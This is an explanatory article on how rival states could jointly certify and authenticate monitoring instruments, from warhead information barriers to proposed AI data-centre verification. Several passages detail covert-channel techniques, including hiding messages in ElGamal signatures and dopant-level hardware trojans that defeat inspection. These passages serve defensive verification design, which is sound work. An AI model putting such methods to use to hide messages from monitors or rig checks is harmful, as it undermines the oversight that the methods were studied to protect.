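# Agreeing in advance how monitoring equipment will be certified and authenticated, from warhead inspections to AI verification

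## Why both sides must trust the same instrument

States that agree to limit their weapons usually want to check that the other side keeps its word, and some of that checking depends on radiation detectors, seals, cameras and the computers that process their readings. In a nuclear disarmament agreement, this equipment works inside the other side's facilities, close to objects whose design is secret, so both sides have to accept it before anyone switches it on. Arms control specialists have worked on this problem since the 1990s. Researchers who study possible international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) have now taken it up too, because rules on AI would need checking inside data centres that also hold secrets.

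Suppose a state declares that a sealed container in its storage hall holds a pit, the plutonium core of a warhead. Inspectors from a rival state may stand next to the container with a detector, but they may not open it. Plutonium gives off gamma rays and neutrons, and a good detector can work out from them which isotopes are inside and roughly how much material there is. The readings could confirm the declaration, but they could also reveal facts about the weapon that its owner has kept secret for decades. The owner therefore fears that the inspectors will learn too much, and the inspectors fear that the owner has rigged the detector.

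Neither fear matters much when the material is not secret. Inspectors already use such detectors to measure nuclear waste and spent fuel, and both sides can read the results, as MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) point out in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. When the container holds a warhead component, the raw reading is itself secret. The usual remedy is an information barrier, a combination of hardware, software and procedures that releases only an agreed answer, such as "more than the threshold amount". This protects the owner's secrets, but it also withholds nearly everything the visitors could have used to check the answer.

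On 16 August 2000, scientists at Los Alamos showed such a system to a delegation of Russian officials. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)*, they measured six properties of a real pit, including its isotopic ratio and whether its mass passed a threshold, and confirmed the declared characteristics without releasing classified information. But the Americans had built the equipment, and a visitor cannot tell from the display alone whether such equipment is reporting a real measurement or has been set up to show the right answers.

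Testing monitoring equipment on known samples is useful, but it will not reveal a "hidden switch", a feature that makes the equipment behave correctly during testing and give altered results in actual use. Tolk (2007) warns of this in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, a presentation from Sandia National Laboratories.

### Certification and authentication

The host is the party whose site, weapons or computers are under inspection. The inspector is the party that checks the host's claims, though many American papers call it the "monitoring party" or "monitor". Certification is how the host assures itself that an instrument is safe to use and will not release secrets. Authentication is how the inspector gains confidence that the instrument's reports reflect the true state of what it measures.

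*Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* (Brotz, 2019) notes that the host's safety, physical security and information security staff all have a stake in certification, so an instrument that leaks nothing could still fail because it is unsafe in a particular building. *Authentication Procedures* (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001), written for a US government task force, says an inspector has to establish that the system was designed to work correctly, that it was assembled as designed, that it functions as designed, and that it contains no hidden features that would pass an item which does not match the declaration. Brotz summarizes both certification and authentication as checking that the equipment does what the parties agreed and has no additional functions.

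Organizations use the same terms differently, which causes confusion. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear material around the world, uses "authentication" for data. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022 edition) defines authentication measures as those that assure the agency that information is genuine and comes from a particular piece of equipment. For the security of the equipment, the IAEA uses "vulnerability assessment", a formal evaluation by the agency or outside experts. Kouzes and colleagues noticed this mismatch in 2001, but their own paper adds to it by using "vulnerability assessment" mainly for the host's search for ways a system might leak. An American official and an IAEA official could therefore agree that a device needs a vulnerability assessment while expecting different people to do it.

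### Who has the instrument last

Either problem is fairly easy to solve alone. If only the host's secrets mattered, the host could build the instrument, keep it under guard and show the inspectors a single light. The inspectors could bring their own detector and read everything on it if only the truth of the result mattered. Both arrangements exist in milder form. In most IAEA inspections, as MacArthur and colleagues describe them, the inspecting side designs, builds and authenticates the system, and the host then gets a chance to certify it. For the Los Alamos demonstration, the host instead designed, built and certified the equipment, and the inspector's chance to authenticate such a system is "often very constrained".

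Certification and authentication are hard to combine because both must hold for the same instrument at the same time, and an examination shows only what state the instrument was in when it was examined. If the inspectors take the detector away to examine it privately after the host has certified it, the host no longer knows what is inside, and its certification is no longer valid. Tolk therefore lists access control among the certification procedures, so that only people the host trusts may be alone with the equipment once the host has certified it. But the inspectors must then rely on a device that the host could have altered after they last saw it. They can't solve this by taking the detector home afterwards, because by then it has measured a secret object.

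Each party wants to be the last to examine the equipment in private, but according to the slides for the Los Alamos paper, they "can't both have it last".

Buying a neutral commercial product does not solve this problem. Brotz counts equipment as host-provided if the host was the last to have sole control of it, whoever made it. A commercial detector that the host bought and prepared before the visit is therefore host-provided, and knowing who made it gives the inspectors very little evidence of whether the host altered it.

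MacArthur and colleagues see the conflict as between traditional ways of working, not necessarily between the parties, who both want the agreement to succeed. They propose a six-step procedure that centers on designing the equipment jointly and having the inspector choose at random among identical copies that the host has certified. Each side must keep track of the right copies at the right times, which they concede in their slides is the difficult part.

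The two sides' demands also seem unbalanced, because the host wants total confidence in certification while the inspector gets only "appropriate" confidence in authentication. MacArthur and colleagues give two reasons why this matters less than it appears to. First, most treaties are reciprocal, so a host that exploits its position knows that it will soon be inspecting the other side's storage hall. Second, either party can veto the system's design, so nobody will use the system for verification if it does not meet the inspector's needs.

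The argument from reciprocity depends on each side being subject to inspection by the other. Brotz points out that in a treaty with many members a state may inspect without ever being inspected, and the prospect of a return visit then gives the host no reason to behave. The veto works in every case, but a party that uses it may be left with no verification at all. Total confidence is better read as a demand than as something a host can reach. Kouzes and colleagues observe that the cost of authentication rises faster than the confidence it provides, and that confidence never reaches 100 per cent however much a party spends. They wrote that about the inspector, but a host looking for hidden leaks in a complicated device faces the same kind of search.

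### The same fears in a data centre

Suppose two governments agree that large AI models may go into service only after passing certain safety tests. Somebody has to check which models run on the specialised chips in each country's data centres. A data centre's owner can declare what the chips did, but to prove it, the owner would have to expose evidence of the work, including the models, which may be worth a great deal to a thief, and whatever customers typed into them.

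Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes the worst of both parties. The host, which he calls the prover, is a government working with all its domestic companies to break the rules without getting caught. The inspector, or verifier, is another such alliance, trying to steal the host's models, code and training data. His design would let the inspector learn only what both sides had agreed to beforehand, in an agreed format. MacArthur and colleagues, by contrast, assume that both parties are committed to the agreement and leave the other case out of their paper. If Cankaya's picture is right, verification must depend less on goodwill and more on the equipment.

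Warhead inspections and data centre verification differ in scale and in whose secrets need protecting. A warhead inspection takes place during a visit, when a detector may have only a handful of containers to measure. Cankaya expects a verification system for data centres to screen millions of pieces of computing work a day, even if it examines only a small random sample. The data centre's host also has to protect secrets belonging to customers who are not party to any agreement.

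The largest difference is that a nuclear inspector can at least start from a detector that works. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a survey led by researchers at RAND, lists "mutually vetted devices" attached to AI chips as one option, but says that many of the technologies it discusses have yet to be built or stress-tested. One proposal of this kind, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), would record a cryptographic fingerprint of all the information that enters or leaves a data centre. In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how outsiders could obtain trustworthy evidence about AI systems. The organisers' report, *AViD Workshop 2026*, says that many of the approaches are not yet ready to deploy at scale.

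Cankaya nevertheless wants a system that parties could deploy within weeks or months of deciding they need it. Rival governments starting from nothing are unlikely to design a device, examine it and argue about the findings in that time. They might manage it if they had already done much of the arguing, so it matters which parts of the acceptance process they can agree on before the instrument exists.

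### Four things to settle early

Accepting an instrument involves several decisions, some of which the parties can make before the device is finished. They can write down what the instrument must do and must never do, choose the tests each side will use to check those requirements, and set the pass mark for each test. These requirements, tests and pass marks are the acceptance criteria. The parties can also adopt an admission rule that sets out who declares the criteria met and whether a party may still refuse the instrument afterwards.

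Requirements look like the best candidate. Brotz argues that once all parties have agreed on the requirements, they can use them to judge any design, whoever drew it. Engineers compare the circuit diagram with the requirements, then the list of connections with the diagram, then the board layout with the list, and each stage that passes becomes the reference for the next. If the requirements are specific and complete, the agreement prohibits any function they don't include, but complete requirements are hard to write for a device that nobody has built.

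The host and the inspector want much the same from a design, which helps. MacArthur and colleagues list principles for each side, and the two lists nearly coincide. Both include a simple and modular system, full documentation, and no "black boxes" from the other side. Only the host insists that a breakdown must not release secrets and that no secrets remain in the machine when the power is off. The inspector cares more about seals and other ways to detect tampering, because the instrument sits in the host's building. These requirements don't depend on what the instrument measures, so they ought to apply to a device on a network cable too.

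Tests are harder to agree on in advance. Some are exact, such as comparing the software in the device with a trusted copy, where a single differing bit is a failure. Others have to establish that two things of different form, such as a circuit diagram and a finished board, perform the same functions. Brotz says that in many cases the tools for this are still being researched or do not exist. Engineers can work on them before there is a treaty by trying them out on ordinary circuits. The inspector also has reasons not to make every test public. Kouzes and colleagues treat the inspector's judgement of how much checking is enough as sensitive information, and they think it is a deterrent if the host does not know every method. An early agreement could therefore set a minimum set of tests and guarantee access for further checks, some of which the inspector would not disclose.

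The pass mark for an instrument is separate from the threshold that the instrument applies to the warhead. Brotz proposes two measures for judging a comparison method. Sensitivity is the share of faithful copies that the method recognises as matching, and specificity is the share of altered copies that it rejects. If both were 0.9, the method would accept one altered board in ten and reject one faithful board in ten, and the parties would spend time arguing about equipment that nobody had altered. Negotiators could write down both numbers early, but it is less clear that they could choose them sensibly before seeing how the methods perform, which may depend on the complexity of the design and the kind of alteration.

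Such numbers also matter to the host. Cankaya points out that an inspector's device could leak one bit of information through each deliberate fault, so the parties would need to agree in advance on a tolerable fault rate.

The IAEA validates its own equipment before authorising it for inspections. Validation confirms that an instrument meets its design requirements and works safely and securely. The IAEA runs both stages itself, but two rival states have no such body above them. Kouzes and colleagues recommended that the parties define and jointly accept authentication procedures for each application and each system, which is close to the opposite of agreeing once and in advance. Joint acceptance of each system gives each party a veto, and giving that up would be a real loss. MacArthur and colleagues cite the veto as one of two reasons why the inspector's needs count as much as the host's.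 If an admission rule accepted any tool that passed the agreed tests, neither party could veto a device at the end of the process. Each would have to use its veto earlier, on the test criteria, before either had seen the device.

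## Information barriers and the instruments built with them

In warhead verification, the instrument both parties must accept is usually a set of radiation detectors behind an information barrier. Each output that engineers remove to protect the host's secrets makes the inspector harder to convince. *Information barriers and authentication* (2001), a conference paper from Los Alamos, argues that engineers must deal with authentication throughout development, not only after building the system.

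### From the detector to the light

*Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* (Kouzes and Fuller, 2001) describes a generic system of this kind. The host's staff place a closed container next to two kinds of detector and run the equipment while the inspectors watch. A crystal of very pure germanium records the energy of gamma rays, and a separate set of detectors counts neutrons. The inspectors may not touch the system or look at its data.

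Suppose the parties have agreed to check that the container holds more than a set amount of plutonium and that the plutonium is weapons-grade, meaning it contains little plutonium-240 compared with plutonium-239. Each plutonium isotope gives off gamma rays at its own energies, so the germanium detector produces a spectrum, a graph whose peaks show which isotopes are present. Göttsche and Kirchner (2014), in *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes*, explain how software works out the ratio of the two isotopes from this graph. The software examines a narrow band around 640 kiloelectronvolts (keV, a unit of energy), where the peaks of both isotopes overlap with one from americium-241, which builds up as plutonium ages. It separates the three peaks before calculating the ratio.

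Plutonium also has peaks at lower energies, but shielding easily hides them. At 150 keV, 0.3 millimetres of lead absorbs half of the gamma rays, while at 600 keV it takes 5.2 millimetres. The inspectors may not know what lies between the plutonium and the detector, so the higher band is the safer choice. In one measurement presented by Göttsche and Kirchner, 12.5 grams of weapons-grade plutonium sat behind 2 millimetres of lead. The peaks around 640 keV were still visible, but those below 170 keV were hard to evaluate.

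Measuring the mass is more complicated because plutonium absorbs much of its own radiation. At 600 keV, 2.4 millimetres of the metal stops half of the gamma rays, so most of those that reach the detector come from near the surface. Gamma rays alone can therefore give only a minimum mass. To estimate the full mass, the system combines the neutron counts with the isotopic ratio. That ratio is also measured near the surface, so the estimate will be wrong if the composition is different deeper inside.

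By now the machine holds a spectrum, a ratio and a mass, all of which the host may regard as secret. Russia, for example, classified the isotopic composition of its plutonium. The software compares the results with the agreed thresholds, and a green light comes on if the item passes or a red light if it fails. A circuit called the security watchdog shuts the system down and erases the data if there is a problem, such as someone opening the equipment with a classified item in place.

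The barrier's shielding, which keeps secrets in, should also keep outside signals from reaching the electronics, because the host could use such a signal to trigger a hidden switch. This makes a hidden switch harder to use but doesn't rule one out, since a switch could also respond to something inside the machine.

Kouzes and Fuller say that these systems may have an open mode, in which inspectors can examine detailed data from unclassified test sources, and a secure mode, which gives only a pass or a fail. Open mode is valuable because detailed data reveal far more about a fault than an incorrect pass or fail does. But a rigged instrument could use the switch between modes, which is part of the normal design, as a trigger to give correct results in open mode and altered ones in secure mode. Inspectors therefore need to test known sources in secure mode as well, and to examine any hardware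 and software that differs between the two modes.

### Thresholds or a reference warhead

The measurement just described is an attribute measurement. The host declares some properties of a warhead that are not secret in themselves, and the instrument checks each one against a threshold. A template measurement instead compares the item's whole radiation signature with that of a reference item and reports whether they match.

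For attributes, the parties must agree beforehand on the list of properties and on the threshold and measurement method for each. Göttsche and Kirchner report that at least one initiative considered a minimum of 500 grams of plutonium. They suggest that a low figure like this might have allowed for shielding that the host had not declared, which would make the measured mass smaller than the real one. A low threshold also keeps the real mass secret, but the further it is below the real value, the more objects that are not warheads can pass. With a threshold of 500 grams, a host could put 600 grams of weapons-grade plutonium in a container, get a green light and keep the warhead.

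The thresholds also have to stay fixed. If inspectors could change the mass threshold on each visit, they could raise it until the light turned red and so narrow down the secret value. A host will therefore want the agreement to cover both the settings and any changes to them.

Templates avoid some of these problems. The host need not declare any quantities, and a lump of plutonium that merely exceeds a minimum mass would be unlikely to match the signature of a complete weapon. But the method works only if the reference item is genuine. If the host supplies a fake at the start, other fakes of the same kind will match it and real warheads will fail. The parties must agree on where the reference item comes from, why the inspector should believe it is genuine, and how close a match has to be. They must also decide whether to store its secret signature under joint guard between visits, or to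 keep the reference item and measure it again each time.

Attributes are therefore easier to settle in advance, because negotiators can write properties and thresholds into a treaty before anyone has built an instrument, which they can't do with a reference warhead. Calibration is still a problem. Instrument makers normally calibrate a detector on samples that resemble what it will measure, and here the inspector may not know what the item looks like inside. Göttsche and Kirchner recommend methods that don't depend on such samples and assume as little as possible about the item. They also expect that a host whose shielding made a result inconclusive would want to declare the shielding or offer another method. An advance agreement would need a procedure for that case, because otherwise an honest host could receive a red light and have no way to contest it.

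### Rules for a design that both sides can check

Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues (2001) wrote *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* for engineers whose equipment a foreign inspector would later have to authenticate. They had in mind the instruments that Russia was to build for a plutonium store at Mayak, but most of their rules apply to any instrument. They argue that an inspector who cannot establish that the measuring system is credible has to take the host's word for it, and that it would be cheaper to take the host's word about what is in the container.

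Most of the rules aim to leave fewer places where somebody could hide something:

- The hardware should have no functions beyond those it needs. Engineers must disable unused components and make unused ports useless.
- Circuit boards should be printed, because inspectors can trace a printed connection more easily than a hand-wired one.
- Identical modules should appear throughout the system, so that inspectors can compare one with another.
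- The operating system should be minimal, or there should be none at all.
- The software must not modify itself, and it should preferably run directly from a memory chip whose contents inspectors can compare with a trusted copy.
- The documentation must be complete. For software this means the source code with comments, the finished program, the instructions for building it and copies of the compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine code.

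The rule about compilers matters because inspectors read source code, while the machine runs the compiled program. Kouzes and Fuller want the inspector to rebuild the program from the source with the same tools and then show that it is identical to the installed one. Without that proof, even a careful reading of the source gives no assurance about the instrument.

Kouzes and Fuller accept that these rules may make an instrument work less well than it could, for instance because it uses an older, simpler processor. They also want the people who will authenticate the system to work with its designers from the start. A designer may save a little money by picking a component with no published source code, but Geelhood and colleagues warn that the inspector then faces a huge bill for reverse engineering, which means working out what the component does from the finished product.

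A host can accept nearly all of this, since a simple and fully documented machine is also easier to search for leaks. The two sides disagree over what the machine stores and how much of it the inspector can access. The host wants an instrument that holds nothing secret when the power is off. Geelhood and colleagues note that recording raw data could help the inspector's private checks, and that authentication will require access to the analogue signals, which are the detectors' unprocessed electrical pulses. With a warhead component in front of the detector, both would expose the information the barrier is meant to protect. The parties can avoid this by allowing such access only with unclassified sources.

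The security watchdog is another example. It exists to benefit the host, but it adds a circuit that can shut down the system and erase its data, so the inspector has to authenticate it too. A host could also misuse it, for example by making it stop any measurement that was about to turn out badly. The parties would need to agree on how many interrupted measurements to tolerate and what happens to an item whose measurement never finishes.

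### Who builds the instrument

The IAEA's ordinary practice is inspector-led, so the inspector knows the equipment well and the host has to search a foreign machine for leaks. This division of work is reasonable when the readings are not secret, because the host loses little if the search misses one.

The material in the Trilateral Initiative was more sensitive. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on ways for the agency to monitor material from weapons programmes. In *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, a history from the London research group VERTIC, Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo write that the initiative began because normal IAEA safeguards were inadequate for this purpose. The partners therefore worked on an information barrier of their own. Göttsche and Kirchner list three attributes for it: the presence of plutonium, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239,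 and a minimum mass. They list the same three for a system called AVNG (Attribute Verification with Neutrons and Gamma Rays).

In the host-led American demonstration of August 2000, scientists at Los Alamos checked those three attributes and added the plutonium's age, the absence of oxide (which indicates metal, the form used in weapons) and the symmetry of the object. The longer list makes cheating harder, because a random piece of plutonium is less likely to have the right age, chemical form and shape. But more attributes don't help a visitor who suspects the instrument is rigged, since a rigged instrument can falsify all six results.

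Kouzes and Fuller nevertheless thought the host would most likely supply the equipment whenever the items were sensitive. In return, the inspector gets the right to examine the design and take duplicates home for private testing. Those tests are evidence about the machine that makes the measurement only to the extent that the inspector can confirm the duplicates match it.

Britain and Norway developed an information barrier in a joint project. After a study of verification methods that began in 1998, Britain offered in 2005 to work with a country that had no nuclear weapons, and Norway joined in 2007. According to Cliff and colleagues, this was the first time a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them had done such work together. Another joint project dealt with managed access, the procedures for letting visitors into a sensitive site. For that project, the partners rehearsed a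 familiarisation visit and then a monitoring visit.

Norway's lack of nuclear weapons also changed the incentives. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids states with nuclear weapons to help others acquire them, and it forbids the others to seek such help. Göttsche and Kirchner point out that the inspector therefore has its own reason to want the barrier to prevent leaks. If a Norwegian inspector had learned how a British warhead worked, this would have created a legal problem for Norway as well as a security problem for Britain. When two nuclear-armed rivals inspect each other, the inspector's government may welcome a leak.

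When both sides build the equipment together, they both know the design from the start, so neither has to reconstruct it later from the other's documents. But joint building does not establish that the unit in use still matches that design. Both the joint and host-led approaches rely on seals, guards and random choices after construction to address that problem.

### What the trials found, and why they stayed trials

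The clearest technical result is in measuring the isotopic ratio. American scientists wrote a program called Pu600 for an attribute measurement project with Russia, and engineers later used its method in the August 2000 demonstration and in another American system. The British and Norwegian team used the same kind of analysis in their own barrier. Göttsche and Kirchner describe the results from both programs as "rather satisfactory", though with some bias, meaning the readings tended to be off in one direction.

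An information barrier hides how close a reading came to the threshold, so nobody can correct the result for a small bias, as readers could if the numbers were published. If the bias raises the ratio, an item near the limit that should pass will fail, and if it lowers the ratio, an item that should fail may pass. The parties would have to measure the bias on unclassified material and allow for it when they set the threshold.

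This history is encouraging for efforts to agree on parts of an instrument early, because several programmes reused one method of analysis. However, that method covers only one attribute of one material. A later American design, the Third Generation Attributes Measurement System, also covers uranium and high explosives, but uranium is harder to measure because even a little shielding hinders its gamma rays. The alternative is to fire neutrons into the item and count those that come back, but this method may need calibration on representative samples that the inspector does not have.

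Göttsche and Kirchner also found that most research had gone into methods that would not release design information, and they called for more work on what the inspecting side would require. The instruments were therefore further along in certification than in authentication. A laboratory that owns warheads would understandably worry first about its own secrets, but an inspector cannot use an instrument that has only been certified.

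The simplest explanation for why none of these systems became a routine inspection tool is that no treaty needed one. When Göttsche and Kirchner wrote in 2014, arms control verification concerned missiles and other delivery vehicles, and inspectors counted warheads only indirectly through the vehicles that carried them. They had no regular use for an instrument that identifies a warhead inside a closed container. Cliff and colleagues show that the demand for verification had little to do with the state of the technology. The START treaty of 1991 had elaborate verification rules, the 2002 treaty on strategic reductions had none, and New START brought strict rules back in 2010.

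Cliff and colleagues, drawing on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, explain that without guidance from governments, technical experts either avoid the disputed questions or solve them on assumptions that policymakers don't share. Warhead instruments fit that description fairly well. Scientists could build and demonstrate a barrier without anyone deciding how much doubt an inspector should accept or what would happen after a red light. Governments negotiating a treaty would have had to decide both. It is hard to say whether these systems were good enough, because no two governments ever had to accept one or face the consequences of refusing it.

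### How a permitted message can hide another

An instrument that outputs only one bit can still reveal more than that. Tolk gives the example of measurement time. A strong source produces a usable spectrum sooner than a weak one, so if an instrument stops as soon as it has enough data, its running time reveals the strength of the source. Parties can deal with this by fixing the measuring time in advance.

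Information can also leak, less obviously, when an unattended sensor sends its results to the inspector's capital. The receiving state needs proof that the message came from its sensor and not from the host. A digital signature, which is a number the sensor computes from the message and a secret key, supplies this proof. Others can check the signature but cannot produce it. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia, discovered that such proofs could carry hidden information through what he called a subliminal channel.

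In 1978, according to Simmons's *The history of subliminal channels* (1998), the United States was considering a protocol that would let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles were in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. According to the textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control*, trucks would shuffle 100 missiles among the silos, so that a surprise attack would have to hit all 1,000. A Soviet sensor in each silo would sign a single bit, "missile" or "no missile", and send it to Moscow through an American monitoring station. Ten hidden bits would have ruined the scheme, because they allow 1,024 combinations, enough to give every silo its own number.

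The Americans had what looked like a good safeguard. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains it with a message of 48 bits followed by 16 zeros. The sensor encrypts all 64 bits with a secret key. The host reads each message before passing it on, using a different key that can decrypt messages but cannot create them. If the host tried to forge a message by sending 64 random bits, the decrypted result would have only a 1 in 65,536 chance of ending in 16 zeros. The receiver can therefore trust the message, and the host can see that it contains only what the parties agreed.

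Now suppose that the sensor's builders have secretly given it two encryption keys. Both produce messages that the host's key decrypts to the same agreed text, but the encrypted versions differ. The sensor uses one key to send a hidden 0 and the other to send a hidden 1. The host decrypts the message, finds the agreed text and passes the message on. The receiver, who knows both keys, encrypts the text with each to see which version arrived.

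Hiding one bit in this arrangement doubles the number of acceptable messages, so a random forgery succeeds once in 32,768 attempts. In general, hiding *l* bits in a scheme with *r* bits of authentication leaves *r* − *l* bits of authentication. Hiding ten bits in the 16-zero example would leave six, so one random forgery in 64 would succeed.

Simmons then showed that some digital signatures carry hidden messages without this loss. One of them is the ElGamal scheme, which uses a large prime number *p* and a public number *g*. The signer has a secret key *x* and publishes *y* = *g*^*x* mod *p*, where "mod *p*" means the remainder after dividing by *p*. To sign a message *M*, the signer picks a fresh random number *k* and computes two values:

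*r* = *g*^*k* mod *p*

*s* = (*M* − *xr*) / *k* mod (*p* − 1)

Anyone can check the signature by confirming that *g*^*M* equals *y*^*r* × *r*^*s*, mod *p*. A receiver who also knows the signing key, *x*, can rearrange the second equation to recover *k*. If the sensor uses a secret message as *k* instead of a random number, the signature still passes the check and the receiver can read the secret. The hidden message can be about as long as the open one. Needing the signing key is a small obstacle when the same government builds the sensor and reads its messages.

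The sensor can send a short message even without sharing the key. In *The Newton Channel*, Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues describe a sensor that tries values of *k* until ten chosen bits of *r* spell out the message. This takes about a thousand attempts on average, which is trivial for a computer. The finished signature is valid, and the host cannot tell from it that the sensor discarded earlier ones.

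The missile plan never went ahead, and accounts of the original flaw are incomplete. According to ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), the US National Security Agency thought Simmons's method worked in theory but would be easy to prevent in practice, and Simmons attributed the plan's end to its cost. One reader of that blog doubted the treaty background and suspected Simmons had confused the Minuteman with the later MX missile. These doubts affect the history more than the mathematics, which anyone can check from his published examples.

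The hidden channel exists because the sensor can choose among several valid signatures for the same message. *Nuclear Command and Control* therefore recommends a deterministic scheme such as RSA, a widely used method that involves no random number. If each permitted answer has only one valid signature, the signature cannot carry hidden information. A host could put that requirement in the acceptance criteria long before anyone builds the sensor, along with a fixed time for sending each message. To confirm that a sensor met the requirement, the host would have to examine the signature method and how the sensor's builders generated its keys, because reading the messages alone would never expose the sensor with two keys.

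## Ways to reduce how much of an instrument must be trusted

The host has to look inside a sensor to check how it signs its messages, and the inspector has to look inside any detector that the host has built. Neither can be sure of the result, because there is no accepted way to show that a complex electronic device contains no hidden function. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, looked back on almost thirty years of information barriers and found none that a host would allow near a classified item and that an inspector would also trust. They attributed this to distrust of the electronics that process the data.

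Tests can miss a hidden switch. Comparing the device with its design also has limits, because a bit-by-bit comparison of its software with a trusted copy helps only if someone has already shown that the copy does what the requirements say and nothing more. Brotz thinks checking the copy against the requirements is likely to leave some doubt even when they match.

### Trojans beneath the wiring

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry. Most trojans that researchers had designed by 2013 added circuits. An examiner can usually find these by stripping the chip layer by layer, photographing each layer and comparing the photographs with the design. In *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (2014), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues designed trojans that add no circuits.

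Chip makers mix small amounts of other elements, called dopants, into the silicon. One type gives a region mobile negative charges and the other positive ones, and their pattern determines how each transistor behaves. Becker and colleagues swapped the types in a few places, which left the wiring above the silicon looking exactly the same. Their simplest example is an inverter, a pair of transistors that turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. After the swap, one transistor permanently connects the output to the supply voltage and the other can no longer connect it to ground, so the inverter always outputs a 1.

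They applied this to a design derived from the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which produces 128-bit numbers. Cryptographic keys depend on such numbers being unpredictable. The trojan reduces the security of each number from 128 bits to *n* bits, where the attacker chooses *n*. If *n* is 32, the attacker has to try only about 4 billion possibilities, which a computer can do easily. The altered generator still passed its built-in self-test, and its output passed a suite of randomness tests from the US standards agency NIST. The numbers come out of an encryption step, so they look random to anyone who doesn't know what the attacker changed.

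A second trojan added a hidden side channel to an encryption circuit designed to resist side-channel attacks, in which an outsider works out secrets from physical traces such as power consumption.

In a treaty instrument, a host that used a trojan to predict a sensor's keys could forge the messages the inspector relies on, and an inspector who had planted a side-channel trojan might read the host's secrets from outside the barrier. But Becker and colleagues noted that nobody had yet reported a hardware trojan in practice.

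Examiners can also compare a chip's power consumption with that of a known good chip. According to Becker and colleagues, this typically detects only trojans that make up at least a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the design. On a chip with a billion transistors, a trojan with tens of thousands of them could go undetected.

Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that examiners can see the dopants, which Becker and colleagues had assumed was not possible in practice. Sugawara's team polished a chip that used the same technique to protect its design from copying, down to the layer where the wiring meets the silicon. The different dopants were hardly distinguishable under an optical microscope, but an electron microscope showed them as lighter and darker spots. Its beam knocks electrons out of the surface, and regions that can easily replace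 the lost electrons look brighter.

The method is laborious. Sugawara and colleagues estimated that an encryption circuit of about 15,000 gates, the basic units of logic, would need 77 images. Distinguishing every combination of dopant and surrounding silicon could take up to 16 times as many, or about 1,200. At the lower rate, a chip with a hundred million gates would need about half a million images. The polishing also destroys the chip, so the chip installed in the instrument can never be one that was examined this way.

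Designers have not managed to prevent trojans at the layout stage either. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which four teams, with 23 chip designers in total, tried to protect layouts for a modern manufacturing process while three experts tried to insert trojans. Even the highly optimised layouts had some weaknesses that the experts could exploit. The parties are therefore unlikely to get proof that a modern chip has no trojans, and several groups of researchers have looked for instruments that depend less on such proof.

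### A processor from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser built their information barrier, IBX II, around a processor simple enough to understand completely. It runs on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s whose 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in today's processors. Other projects have photographed the 6502, reconstructed its whole circuit and built a working replica out of individual transistors. The barrier's software takes up about 4,000 bytes, short enough for both parties to read every instruction, whereas one of the earlier American attribute systems ran on Windows XP.

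An old processor makes the instrument harder to rig because it has little spare capacity for a hidden program. Kütt and Glaser also find it implausible that anyone in the 1970s planted a weakness in the processor that would defeat an instrument not yet designed.

IBX II makes a template measurement. A sodium-iodide crystal detects gamma rays, and the computer sorts them by energy into 256 channels and then merges these into 12 broad bands. It compares the count in each band, *M*, with the count for the reference item, *T*, and adds up the differences:

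χ² = Σ (*M* − *T*)² / *T*

If the reference item gives 10,000 counts in a band and the inspected item gives 10,300, that band adds 9 to the total. An item passes if the total stays below an agreed limit.

In the trial, the reference item was a cobalt-60 source, and the false item was the same source with some weak caesium-137 added. Kütt and Glaser measured each item 150 times, and the two sets of totals were clearly distinct. The system performed about as well as a modern detector. But the trial used the reference item itself as the genuine item, whereas two real warheads of one type differ in age and manufacture. Kütt and Glaser chose their limit of 100 arbitrarily, and they say the parties would have to allow for these differences when negotiating the limit.

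Besides the processor, the instrument has two added circuit boards, which supply high voltage to the detector and turn its pulses into numbers. One carries a commercial power module, which Kütt and Glaser say they could replace with simple components, and the other carries a converter chip that the inspector would also have to examine. Factories still make the 6502, and a host could fit a modern chip in an old case, so the argument from age applies only to chips that the parties can show to be old. Kütt and Glaser plan to look for ways to confirm a component's age, or to compare it with the known circuit using high-resolution X-rays.

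Even a machine this simple can leak information. The prototype has the timing problem that Tolk warned about, because it stops after 262,144 counts (two to three minutes at the expected inspection rate) rather than after a fixed time.

The old processor makes the acceptance tests shorter. Engineers can compare the chip with a published circuit and the 4,000-byte program with an agreed copy, and neither reference will change when a manufacturer brings out a new model. The parties would still need to test the converter and the detector, and to set a limit for the comparison.

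### Host hardware, inspector software

Other designs accept a modern, programmable chip and divide responsibility for it. Sandia had already built an instrument called TRIS with two separate sides. The "red" side processed the secret measurement and passed a non-secret result to the "black" side, which communicated with the user. In *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2024) keep this separation but have the host supply the red side's hardware and the inspector supply its firmware, the program that runs on it. Each party also brings its own black side.

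This arrangement gives each party control over what worries it most. The host knows that the inspector has not put a transmitter or extra memory in the circuits that handle the host's secrets. Because the inspector's own program calculates the result and the inspector can read it on its own equipment, the host cannot fake a result just by rigging the light.

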